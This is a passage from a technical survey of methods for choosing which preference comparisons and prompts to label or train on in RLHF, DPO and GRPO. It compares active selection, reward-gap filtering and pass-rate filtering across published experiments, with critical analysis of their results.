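For each prompt, the method of Das and colleagues finds the pair of responses whose reward gap is most uncertain. It then selects the most uncertain of these pairs for labelling. They prove that the worst-case loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels, so four times as many labels roughly halve it.

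They tested a simplified version on GPT-2 and film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the judge. A reward model trained on 5% of the comparisons, chosen actively, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. A second test used Gemma 2B and the Anthropic-HH dialogues (a public set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness), with 2,000 labels for each method. The language model trained with the active method's reward model won 60% of comparisons against the other method's.

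The training pool in the second test favoured active selection. Das and colleagues used a separate reward model to measure the gap in every pair, then built a pool in which 56% of pairs had a gap between −1 and 1, compared with about 43% of the pairs available. Random choice wastes more labels when more pairs have gaps in this range. In both tests, the method chose among ready-made sets of one prompt and two responses, so we cannot tell from the results whether the gain came from choosing the prompt or choosing the pair of responses.

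#### D-optimal selection in practice

Shen and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing which comparisons to label when training reward models, including random choice, label entropy, maximum difference and two versions of D-optimal design. They used responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B to prompts from the helpful and harmless parts of Anthropic-HH, with an existing reward model as the judge. To test each new reward model, they had it rank 500 responses to each of 2,000 unseen prompts, then measured its agreement with the judge's ranking and the judge's score for its top response. Both D-optimal versions did better than the other rules and varied less between runs.

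There are too many ways to choose 125 comparisons from thousands to check them all, so Shen and colleagues approximate the best batch. They start with all the candidates and, for each one, calculate how much the determinant would fall if it had slightly less weight. This amounts to ranking the candidates by p(1 − p)·ΔφᵀM⁻¹Δφ, where M is the information in the whole pool.

The shortcut scores each comparison separately, so two copies of the same comparison get the same score and both may enter the batch. That may be one reason D-optimal selection worked better with smaller batches, since each round of selection uses the labels from earlier rounds. Frequent retraining was practical in these experiments because the reward model was a small network that took stored features of each text as input, and retraining it on 10,000 labels took a few minutes.

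Shen and colleagues also let the judge compare responses to different prompts. Learning was faster with these comparisons under most selection rules, and label entropy improved the most. This is probably because two responses to one prompt with nearly equal scores are often nearly identical, whereas equally good responses to different prompts usually differ in many features. A reward model can score any two texts, but a person might struggle to decide whether a recipe is better than a sonnet, so the advantage may not carry over to human judges.

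#### Stopping when the preference is clear

D-optimal design keeps reducing uncertainty about the weights even where the judge's preference is already clear. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that this wastes labels if the aim is to predict which response wins. Suppose one pair has a reward gap of 3 ± 2 and another has a gap of 0.3 ± 0.5. The first interval is wider but lies entirely above zero, so the winner is known. The second contains zero, so the winner is still uncertain.

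Their simpler rule scores each pair by subtracting the size of the estimated gap from the margin of uncertainty. The first pair scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the second scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the second is chosen for labelling. Two identical responses score zero, because they have no gap and no uncertainty about it. The rule avoids the worst mistake of label entropy, which is to pick such pairs first.

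Zhao and Jun show the possible saving in an example with d pairs, each testing a different weight. The true gap is 1 for every pair except one, which has a small gap, ε. A rule that equalises the uncertainty of all the pairs needs a number of labels proportional to d/ε², because it treats every pair like the hardest one. Their rule needs a number proportional to d + 1/ε². Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, the first rule needs 10,000 labels and theirs needs 200.

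They also give a more elaborate algorithm that plans its labels in rounds and sets aside pairs once the winner is clear. It chooses how often to label each pair to minimise the largest ratio of uncertainty to true gap. The main term in the number of labels it needs is within a constant factor of the theoretical minimum, and that factor grows with the largest true gap. It is about 2.8 if no gap exceeds 3, and about 19 if gaps reach 5.

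A drawback of trying to predict every winner is that the smallest gaps need the most labels and matter least. At a gap of 0.01, the term 1/ε² is 10,000, although the judge is nearly indifferent and either response would do. The sizes of the gaps also matter when reinforcement learning weighs reward against its penalty, and a reward model can predict every winner correctly but still get those sizes wrong.

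Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on the human labels in Anthropic-HH, using a reward model that trained a single layer on fixed features from Gemma 2 2B. With this rule, the reward model predicted held-out preferences more accurately than with any of five alternatives. D-optimal design did well early and then improved little, while label entropy started slowly but ended close to the simpler rule. In a further test, each reward model picked the best of eight responses to a prompt, and two stronger reward models scored the choices. The simpler rule was ahead on average in every comparison, but its lead over D-optimal design was small, and some confidence intervals included zero.

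### Nine rules on the same prompts

*ActiveUltraFeedback* tests rules for choosing comparisons, both for reward models and for language models trained directly with DPO. The prompts come from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 60,000. The responses come from 30 open-weight models in 12 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The judge, Qwen 3 235B, scores each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average is labelled as preferred.

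Five of the nine rules use the ensemble's predictions. The other four do not:

- Random takes any two responses.
- The UltraFeedback rule has the judge score four random responses, then pairs the best with one of the other three.
- MaxMin has the judge score all 30 and pairs the best with the worst.
- DeltaQwen always prefers the response of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model to that of the 0.6-billion one, without asking the judge.

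The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, on the dataset each rule produced, once with DPO and once as a reward model. The DPO column gives the gain in average score across four benchmarks, from 0.506 before this training. The benchmarks are GSM8K for mathematics, IFEval for following instructions, TruthfulQA, and AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares responses. The next column gives the gain from 0.290 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

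| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | DPO gain | Reward model gain | Average gap in the judge's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 | 0.96 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 0.036 | 0.287 | 0.94 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 | 3.32 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 | 1.63 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 | 0.51 |
| DTS | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 | 0.27 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.016 | 0.230 | 0.18 |
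| DRTS | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 | 2.78 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 | 2.59 |

The study treats differences below 0.008 in the DPO column and below 0.02 in the reward model column as noise. By that standard, DRTS and DeltaUCB are tied for DPO, and both do much better than random choice.

InfoMax, which selects for uncertainty, did much worse than random choice for DPO. For reward models it did slightly better, but the difference of 0.019 is just within the noise. In repeats on three other sets of prompts, InfoMax produced the better reward model on two and the worse one on the third. InfoMax mostly selected small, older models, whose responses varied in quality. The judge gave even its preferred responses an average of only 3.67 out of 5, compared with 4.52 under random choice.

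DTS and MaxMinLCB failed for the opposite reason. They were designed to find the best response, and both responses in their pairs averaged above 4.5, so DPO had to raise the probability of one good response relative to another that was almost as good.

DeltaQwen had the largest DPO gain and by far the smallest reward model gain. Its pairs always come from the same two language models, so a reward model could learn to recognise the larger one's style instead of the quality of the response. The study attributes the poor reward model result to this lack of variety.

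#### How solid the gains are

AlpacaEval 2 accounts for more than half of DeltaUCB's average DPO gain. Without it, DeltaUCB's lead over random choice is smaller but still clear, with an average gain of 0.067 on the other three benchmarks compared with 0.036.

The reward model result is less certain. Over five runs with different random seeds, DeltaUCB's DPO gain averaged 0.101, well above the figure for random choice. Its reward model gain averaged 0.282, down from 0.339 in the main table and barely above the 0.278 for random choice. Tuning may explain part of the drop. For each rule that used the ensemble, the researchers tried 12 settings and chose those with the best benchmark results, separately for DPO and for reward models. Picking the best of several noisy results exaggerates the winner's performance. On the other three sets of prompts, DeltaUCB's reward model gain exceeded that of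 random choice by 0.039, 0.023 and 0.023, so a small advantage seems likely.

DPO produced a better model with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 pairs chosen at random. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full original dataset. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random choice also did well once it had many pairs, so DRTS and DeltaUCB mainly made learning faster.

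DeltaUCB reduces labelling but needs more computation than random choice, because it chooses among 30 responses per prompt, while random choice needs only two. Generating all the responses took about 600 GPU hours, and the selection loop took 32. A smaller pool from the five largest and five smallest models worked nearly as well as all 30. The label count excludes those previously used to train Skywork-Reward, whose features the ensemble depends on.

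### Random choice among a model's own responses

In online DPO, the language model being trained writes the responses, and the judge labels new pairs throughout training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in this setting and found no consistent benefit.

Their active method picks the prompts with the highest policy entropy, then, among those, the pairs with the largest gap in DPO implicit reward. A large gap means the model already strongly favours one response. DPO multiplies its update on a pair by one minus the probability that the implicit rewards give to the judge's choice. At a gap of 3, this factor is 0.05 if the judge agrees with the model and 0.95 if the judge disagrees. The method is therefore useful when it finds pairs on which the model is confidently wrong, and otherwise uses labels on pairs that produce only small updates.

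Oh and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2B on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with 10,000 examples for each task. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on general instructions only. The judges included a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork-Reward V2 Qwen3 8B), one specialised in safety (Beaver 7B) and three sizes of GPT-5. They ran each experiment with three random seeds, and measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's and how training changed accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

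Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. These six combinations show the range:

| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3 1.7B | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork, Qwen3 1.7B | 61% | 62% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
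| General, GPT-5, Qwen2.5 7B | 55% | 49% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma 2B | 55% | 76% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma 2B | 79% | 97% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| General, DeBERTa, Llama 3.2 3B | 81% | 44% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

(Accuracy changes are in percentage points.)

Active selection also took about 20 times as long, 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and training compared with 9. When experts provide the labels, a real gain could justify three minutes of computing because their labels are so expensive. When a cheap reward model provides them, the developer could use the time to label many more random pairs instead.

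The main exception was Gemma 2B on harmlessness. With either the Beaver or the DeBERTa judge, some runs using random selection collapsed, meaning the model lost much of its general ability, while runs using active selection stayed stable. Llama 3.2 3B showed the same pattern on harmlessness with the DeBERTa judge. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce variance where training is fragile.

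The evidence for this is weak because each average covers only three runs. For Gemma 2B with the Beaver judge, the average change was −9.6 points with a standard deviation of 15.9. One run that lost 28 points and two that lost nothing would produce almost the same figures. On general instructions, the active runs sometimes collapsed instead, as in the last row of the table, and with the Skywork judge both methods collapsed.

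### Why the results differ

Neither InfoMax in *ActiveUltraFeedback* nor the entropy-based method of Oh and colleagues reliably beat random choice for DPO. The large DPO gains came from rules that paired very good responses with very bad ones.

Whether the developer trains a reward model or uses DPO explains part of the pattern. A reward model has to estimate the judge's preferences, so labels that reduce uncertainty about them are directly useful. Shen and colleagues, and Zhao and Jun, studied this task, and InfoMax came closest to succeeding on it. DPO uses each label to change the language model, and a label that settles a close question between two poor responses teaches the model little about writing a good one.

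The source of the responses probably matters at least as much. A pool of models ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters produces both excellent and terrible answers to the same prompt, so a selection rule can find pairs that differ widely in quality. Several answers from one model tend to be of similar quality, so a random pair is nearly as good as a chosen one. An experiment in *ActiveUltraFeedback* supports this. DRTS lost much of its benefit when the pool included only the 15 largest models, but it remained fairly effective with the 15 smallest, whose quality still varied.

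Frozen features also help active selection. Zhao and Jun, like Shen and colleagues, left the language model unchanged and trained only a small network or a single layer on top of it, so an estimate of which features need more labels stays roughly valid from one round to the next. Oh and colleagues trained the language model itself, so its entropy and implicit rewards shifted as it learned. The final models in *ActiveUltraFeedback* also changed during training, but its best rules selected pairs for their difference in quality, which doesn't depend on the model being trained. A feature that one network has yet to learn, by contrast, may have no meaning in another.

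These explanations are partly untested because the two DPO studies used different rules, responses and judges. Running DeltaUCB on a single model's own responses, with the same judge and number of labels, would show how much of its advantage comes from the varied pool. Ideally, the test would also use human judges. Of the experiments above, only the Anthropic-HH tests by Das and colleagues and by Zhao and Jun trained reward models on human labels. The others used labels from reward models, a classifier or AI judges, which may be more consistent than people. The choice of comparison may therefore look more or less important in those experiments than it would with human labels.

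## Choosing labelled pairs by the size of the reward gap

Many researchers use the reward gap to decide which labelled pairs to train on, but they disagree about whether to keep the pairs with small gaps or large ones. The conflict is clearest on UltraFeedback, where Qi and colleagues kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, while Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, kept the 10% with the largest. Both groups trained language models with DPO, and on AlpacaEval 2 their models did about as well as models trained on the full dataset, or better.

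### The case for small gaps

Qi and colleagues use an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 as the selector, the model that supplies the implicit reward gaps. They train a 2-billion-parameter reward model and an 8-billion-parameter language model on the chosen pairs.

Their argument starts from the DPO gradient. If Δ is the implicit reward gap on a pair, the gradient has size

σ(−Δ) × ‖∇Δ‖,

where ‖∇Δ‖ measures how strongly the gap responds to changes in the model's parameters. The factor σ(−Δ), familiar from the discussion of online DPO, shrinks as the gap grows. Pairs with small gaps should therefore cause larger updates, which Qi and colleagues take as a sign that the model has more to learn from them.

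This leaves out the second factor, ‖∇Δ‖. Two nearly identical responses have a gap close to zero, but ‖∇Δ‖ is also close to zero, so the update is tiny. The gap also comes from the selector, not the model being trained. At the start of DPO, the new model is identical to its reference, so its gap is 0 and σ(−Δ) is 0.5 on every pair. The selector's gap can help only by predicting which pairs the new model will be slow to learn.

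The experiments give the rule more support than the theory does. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for the reward models, and win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the language models, adjusted for the AI judge's liking for long answers:

| Dataset | Reward model: smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All pairs | DPO: smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
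| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

Choosing pairs with small reward gaps beats choosing at random in every comparison. In most comparisons it also beats two rules from other kinds of training, one that picks text that is hard to compress and one that picks examples unlike those already chosen. But the DPO gains over random choice are only about one point, and with AlpacaEval's 805 questions, a win rate near 18% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the agreement across four datasets is more convincing than any single result.

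The reward models also did worse on reasoning. With the Skywork data, accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench was 61% with small-gap training pairs, 63% with random pairs and 84% with all pairs. Small-gap pairs led to lower reasoning accuracy than random pairs for three of the four datasets.

### Wrong labels and lessons that do not carry over

A large update helps only if the label is right. Qi and colleagues limit their argument to gaps of zero or more, but their signed ranking puts pairs with negative gaps first, and these are the pairs where the selector disagrees with the label.

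Suppose 5% of labels are wrong, and the selector's gap in favour of the truly better response is normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The selector then picks the better response 84% of the time. A wrong label reverses the sign of the gap, so about 35% of labels are wrong in the tenth of pairs with the lowest signed gaps, compared with fewer than one in a thousand in the tenth with the highest. If the developer ranks pairs by absolute gap instead, 5% of labels are wrong at every gap size, because reversing a label changes only the gap's sign.

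Wrong labels among the hardest pairs may explain one result from Qi and colleagues. On SHP, their reward model scored 62.8% when trained on the hardest 5% of pairs, against 70.6% for the hardest 10% and 71.1% for the hardest 15%. The hardest 5% contains about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the tenth of UltraFeedback that gave 73.3%, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the whole drop. But they did not train on a random 5% for comparison, so wrong labels are only one possible cause.

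A correctly labelled pair may still teach the model something that doesn't help on other pairs. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this by measuring each pair's influence. A pair has high influence when its gradient points in the same direction as the average gradient on 3,000 validation pairs. They trained two small models, Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B, on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, split those pairs into thirds by influence, and continued training on each third separately.

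Training on the low-influence third lowered the loss on the training pairs but raised it on unseen ones. The middle third worked best. The high-influence third widened the gap on a few pairs and narrowed it on many others, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as overfitting. Influence tended to rise with the model's implicit reward gap (correlation 0.67 for the Llama model), so what the model learned from pairs with small gaps was less likely to generalize to unseen pairs.

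### The case for large gaps

Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, try to separate the effect of the gap from other differences between studies. They assume access to an oracle reward model, whose scores they treat as correct, and compare reward model training, DPO and GRPO. Larger gaps consistently led to better results, particularly with smaller base models, and the advantage remained when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the 20% of pairs with the largest gaps often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth as much training.

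With an oracle, a small gap means that the two responses really are similar in quality, so errors in the reward model can't fully explain the disadvantage of small gaps. This disadvantage also agrees with the one-feature example in the section on information, where a label provides no information at a gap of 0 and the most at a gap of 2.4.

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) keep the pairs with the largest absolute reward gaps, measured by a reward model that they first train on the same data. They argue that a single label distorts preferences less when nearly everyone would agree. If 60% of people would prefer response A, an ideal dataset would give A a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.4, but most datasets record a single label for each pair, which gives one response all the weight.

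To check the measure, GPT-4 judged 512 pairs from Anthropic-HH 12 times each. It agreed with the original labels less than half the time on the fifth of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, and 83% of the time on the fifth with the largest.

They then trained new reward models on different shares of the data and used each one to train a language model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. GPT-4 compared the results with the preferred responses in the dataset:

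| Language model | All pairs | Best random selection | Best large-gap selection | Share kept by large-gap selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 65% | 62% | 70% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80% | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 69% | 75% | 50% |

Lin and colleagues chose the best share of pairs to keep for each rule after seeing the results, which makes both rules look better than they should compared with the full dataset. That doesn't explain why selecting pairs with large gaps beat random choice by 6 to 9 points. When they kept the pairs with the smallest gaps instead, the reward models' accuracy fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing.

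Deng and colleagues make a related argument that label noise shrinks the estimated rewards towards zero, and that choosing pairs with large gaps pushes them back up. Suppose the true reward gap is 3, so a judge should prefer the better response 95% of the time. If one label in ten is flipped at random, the observed rate falls to 86%, which corresponds to a gap of only 1.8.

Deng and colleagues also found that the size of a pair's gap depends on which reward is used to measure it. On UltraFeedback, the gap from an outside reward model was only weakly correlated with the gap in implicit reward, and some pairs had a large positive gap by one measure and a strongly negative gap by the other. But implicit gaps from two Llama models of different sizes agreed well. They therefore turn each gap into a probability that the label is right and combine the probabilities, so a pair ranks high only if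 none of its probabilities is low. Training on the 10% of UltraFeedback selected this way improved AlpacaEval 2 results by 3 to 8 points over training on the full dataset.

The largest possible gap isn't always best, however. *ActiveUltraFeedback* got good DPO results by pairing very good responses with very bad ones, but *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), using 200 responses per prompt, found that the most extreme pair in most cases did worse than a pair with one response about two standard deviations above the mean reward and the other about two below. Pairs with small gaps did poorly there too.

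### Pairs too difficult for the model

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, give another reason to avoid small gaps, which is that some pairs may be too difficult for the model being trained. They first checked whether difficulty is a stable property. For 300 test pairs, they recorded the training step after which a model's implicit reward gap stayed above a fixed threshold. The models learned the pairs in much the same order across 40 runs, which covered four models and different samples of training data.

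Recording the learning step for a whole dataset would take too much computation, so Gao and colleagues use validation loss instead. They split the data in half, train a model on each half with DPO, and compute its loss on the other half. They do this three times and average the results. The average loss had a correlation of about 0.93 with the average learning step.

Validation loss is close to being a reward gap in disguise. The loss on a pair is −log σ(Δ), which is 0.05 at an implicit gap of 3, 0.69 at 0 and 3.05 at −3. The pairs with the highest loss are therefore roughly those with the smallest signed gap, the kind that Qi and colleagues keep. The main difference is that Gao and colleagues measure it with copies of the model they mean to train. (Gaps from outside reward models tracked validation loss poorly, as a later section explains.)

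Training on the easier half of UltraFeedback gave length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 27.1% for Mistral 7B and 24.9% for Llama 3 8B, compared with 15.1% and 18.2% for ordinary DPO. The ordinary DPO scores came from another paper, so different training settings may account for part of the gain. In a more controlled comparison, the easy pairs worked about as well in random order as when sorted from easy to hard, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the difficult pairs.

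The claim about capacity is based on results from three sizes of Qwen 2.5. The best share of the data to keep was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. These results support the claim, but they cover only one model family and one small dataset. The same pattern would also appear if larger models coped better with wrong labels.

Gao and colleagues tried to rule out wrong labels by flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, which did not help. This shows only that most of those labels were not wrong. If 30% had been wrong, flipping them all would have made 70% wrong. The paper's examples suggest that some were wrong. In one of the hardest pairs, the prompt asks for punctuation, but the answer labelled as better is a rambling one with a travel description, while the other is just the punctuated phrase.

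Leaving out difficult pairs also removed useful training examples. Mistral 7B scored 41% on GSM8K before preference training, 30% after ordinary DPO and 14% after training on the easier half of the pairs, though some of its answers were correct but in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 29%. Selecting pairs with small gaps had also hurt reasoning in Qi and colleagues' experiments. Selecting pairs by gap alone can change the mix of subjects, whether the small or the large gaps are kept.

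### Preference variance

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, rate prompts rather than pairs, before anyone labels a comparison. They sample five responses to a prompt, score them with an outside reward model, and convert the reward gap between each pair of responses into a predicted preference p. Each pair counts in both orders, so the average of p is always one half. Preference variance is the average of (p − ½)². It is 0 if all the responses have the same score and approaches 0.25 if every comparison has a clear winner.

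Suppose the responses to one prompt have rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, and the responses to another have rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first prompt has the larger maximum gap, but the second has the higher preference variance (0.13 compared with 0.10), because more of its comparisons have a clear winner.

Guo and colleagues trained two language models with DPO on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance. Across two datasets, the models' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were always higher than when they were trained on a random half, but only by 0.2 to 3.4 points. In six further comparisons, choosing prompts by preference variance always did better than choosing them by their maximum gap, again by a small margin (0.4 to 2.1 points).

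Another experiment used UltraFeedback's original labels. Guo and colleagues call these labels human, but an AI model produced the ratings behind them. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest preference variance gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. The experiment did not include a random 10% for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the choice of prompts.

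The theory supports the method less well than these results do. Guo and colleagues prove an upper bound on the DPO gradient that shrinks as preference variance falls, so high variance allows a large gradient but doesn't guarantee one. The bound also uses the variance under the trained model's own implicit rewards. These rewards are all zero at the start of DPO, so the variance is zero too, yet an informative label still produces an update.

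Preference variance, like discrimination, measures separation rather than level. But discrimination concerns differences between respondents, while preference variance describes how far apart one reward model scores the responses of one language model. Preference variance changes as the language model learns, and doubling all the rewards increases it.

Preference variance is more closely related to the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome than to discrimination. If a share q of the responses are right and the reward model separates right from wrong responses by a wide gap, preference variance is half of q(1 − q), the pass-or-fail variance. A reward model that gave widely spread scores at random would also produce high preference variance, whereas random outcomes give an item zero discrimination.

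### What could explain the conflict

| Study | What it favours | Whose gap | Models trained | Training method | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Smallest 10% | Implicit reward of a separate 8B model | 2B reward model, 8B language model | Reward model, DPO | RewardBench, AlpacaEval 2 |
| Deng and colleagues | Largest 10% | Outside reward model and implicit reward of small models | Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, mostly 3B to 8B | DPO | AlpacaEval 2 |
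| Wibisono and colleagues | Largest 20% | Oracle reward model | Several sizes | Reward model, DPO, GRPO | Comparison with the full dataset |
| Gao and colleagues | Easiest 50% | Implicit reward of copies of the trained model | 7B to 9B; 3B to 14B in the size test | DPO | AlpacaEval 2 and two other AI-judged tests |
| Lin and colleagues | Largest 40–60% | Reward model trained on the same data | 3B and 7B | Reward model with PPO, DPO | GPT-4 comparisons |
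| Guo and colleagues | Prompts with high preference variance | Outside reward models, 1B to 8B | 7B and 8B | DPO | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard |

Model size can't explain the conflict. Gao et al. and Wibisono et al. both found that smaller models depend more on easy pairs. But Qi et al. succeeded with difficult pairs on models of 2 and 8 billion parameters, well within the range where others found easy pairs worked better.

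Wibisono and colleagues found an advantage for large gaps with all three training methods they tested, but the choice of method still matters. In *Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024), DPO did better with 20,000 easy pairs than with all 80,000, while PPO did best with the full set of prompts. PPO generates new responses, so a prompt whose original pair was nearly tied can still be useful.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* tests another change of method. With 5,000 pairs at each level of difficulty, DPO did worse as the gap in the AI judge's ratings shrank, possibly because DPO on two similar responses can lower the probability of both. The smallest-gap pairs did help in supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the preferred response and ignores the other, so the preferred responses were still worth learning from. This benefit from fine-tuning doesn't explain the results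 of Qi and colleagues, who used small-gap pairs for DPO itself.

Wrong labels explain only part of the conflict. In the example with 5% wrong labels, pairs with small signed gaps were far more likely to be mislabelled than pairs with small absolute gaps. Yet Qi and colleagues found that reward models trained on pairs with small signed gaps beat random choice, while Lin and colleagues found that those trained on pairs with small absolute gaps did worse than guessing. If wrong labels were the only cause, we would expect the opposite result, though the two studies also used different data and tests.

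The evaluation can change which method looks best. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, the method of Gao and colleagues raised Llama 3 8B's raw win rate from 17% to 30%, but the length-controlled rate fell slightly, from 9.4% to 8.9%, so much of the gain in that test came from longer answers. But several studies on both sides report length-controlled win rates, so this doesn't settle the question either.

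The choice of selector is a more promising explanation, because Deng and colleagues found weak agreement between implicit and outside reward gaps. Researchers have tested it only in part. Qi and colleagues tried two other selectors on the Skywork data, and the reward model's accuracy changed by about one point. Gao and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model to rank pairs for a 7-billion-parameter one, which helped less than the larger model's own ranking. Both experiments changed the selector but still chose pairs from the same end of the ranking.

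Qi and colleagues included the method of Gao and colleagues as a baseline, keeping 10% of the data. With DPO, it did no better than random choice on any of the four datasets. But Gao and colleagues kept 50%, and they warn that keeping too little leaves only the simplest pairs. Qi and colleagues also describe the baseline as choosing pairs with large margins and low reward-model uncertainty, whereas Gao and colleagues used validation loss. A fairer test would rank one dataset with a single selector, train the same model separately on the smallest-gap tenth, the largest-gap tenth and a random tenth, and have people recheck a sample of labels from each.

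## Choosing prompts during reinforcement learning

Developers can select labelled preference pairs once, before training starts, but in reinforcement learning they have to keep choosing prompts as the model changes. Most studies of this problem use GRPO to train models on mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

### Groups that carry no signal

A group of answers that are all correct or all wrong teaches the model nothing under GRPO, because every reward equals the group's mean. With a pass rate of p, all the answers in a group of eight are correct with probability p⁸ and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)⁸. The chance of a mixed group is therefore 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸:

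| Pass rate | Mixed group of 8 | Mixed group of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 57% | 81% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 8% | 15% |

Groups that mix correct and wrong answers do not all count equally. If one answer in eight is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If four of the eight are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. The absolute advantages sum to 5.3 in the first group and 8 in the second, so the first total is 66% of the second. Without division by the standard deviation, it would be 44%. GRPO's normalisation therefore gives more weight to a rare success on a hard prompt or a rare failure on an easy one.

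It cannot help when no attempt succeeds. Averaged over all groups, including those with no signal, a prompt with a 10% pass rate has 45% of the weight of a prompt with a 50% pass rate, and a prompt with a 1% pass rate has 6%. The 60% and 20% figures in the section on information apply to very large groups.

### Sampling first and discarding

To test their pass-rate filter, Bae and colleagues started from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, fine-tuned it on 1,100 worked solutions, and then trained it with GRPO on problems from NuminaMath, a large public collection. These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

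| Pass rates kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All (plain GRPO) | 26.3 |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 28.1 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9 |

The published average in the second row is 27.3, but the five scores it is based on average 28.1. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the band from 0.3 to 0.7 raised the average from 39.6 to 41.8, while removing only the unanimous groups raised it to 39.9. The most often quoted gain, from 3.3% to 13.3% on the AIME competition, is three more correct answers out of 30.

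Filters that removed only hard prompts or only easy ones scored between 23.8 and 25.9, below plain GRPO. This is odd, because one of them removed only prompts with a pass rate of zero, and replacing those should do no harm. Bae and colleagues also rewarded format and language, which may have made some of those prompts useful. Or the results may vary by a point or two from run to run, in which case the differences between neighbouring bands mean little.

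Choosing the prompts once, before training, captured part of the benefit of choosing them at every step. With the band from 0.2 to 0.8, selecting at every step gave 29.8, while selecting once gave 28.4 using a larger model's pass rates and 26.3 using the starting model's own. Prompts that the learner passed about half the time late in training had been much harder for the starting model.

Filtering prompts by pass rate requires extra sampling. If pass rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, every number of correct answers from 0 to 16 would be equally likely in a group of 16. The band from 0.3 to 0.7 accepts 5 to 11 correct answers, so filling a batch of 16 prompts would take about 39 groups. The band from 0.4 to 0.6 accepts only 7 to 9, so filling the same batch would take about 91. In the experiments, the narrowest band overtook plain GRPO's best validation result in less than half the updates,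 but Bae and colleagues warn that such strict filtering can lengthen training overall. It also discards a hard prompt when the model finally solves it once in 16 attempts.

*SPEED-RL* (2025) reduces the sampling needed by generating only four to eight answers at first and completing the group only for prompts that qualify. A prompt the model cannot solve can then be rejected after four answers instead of, for example, 16. But if a prompt has a pass rate of 10%, the model fails it four times in a row 66% of the time, so a short screening also rejects many hard prompts that the model could learn from.

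### Predicting the pass rate

A developer who could predict pass rates would not need to sample answers just to reject them. In *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2025) train a value model, a second network that predicts the pass rate from the prompt. They update it alongside the language model so that its predictions reflect the language model's current ability. In preliminary experiments across several models and datasets, they found that prompts with a pass rate of about 50% gave the fastest progress per sample.

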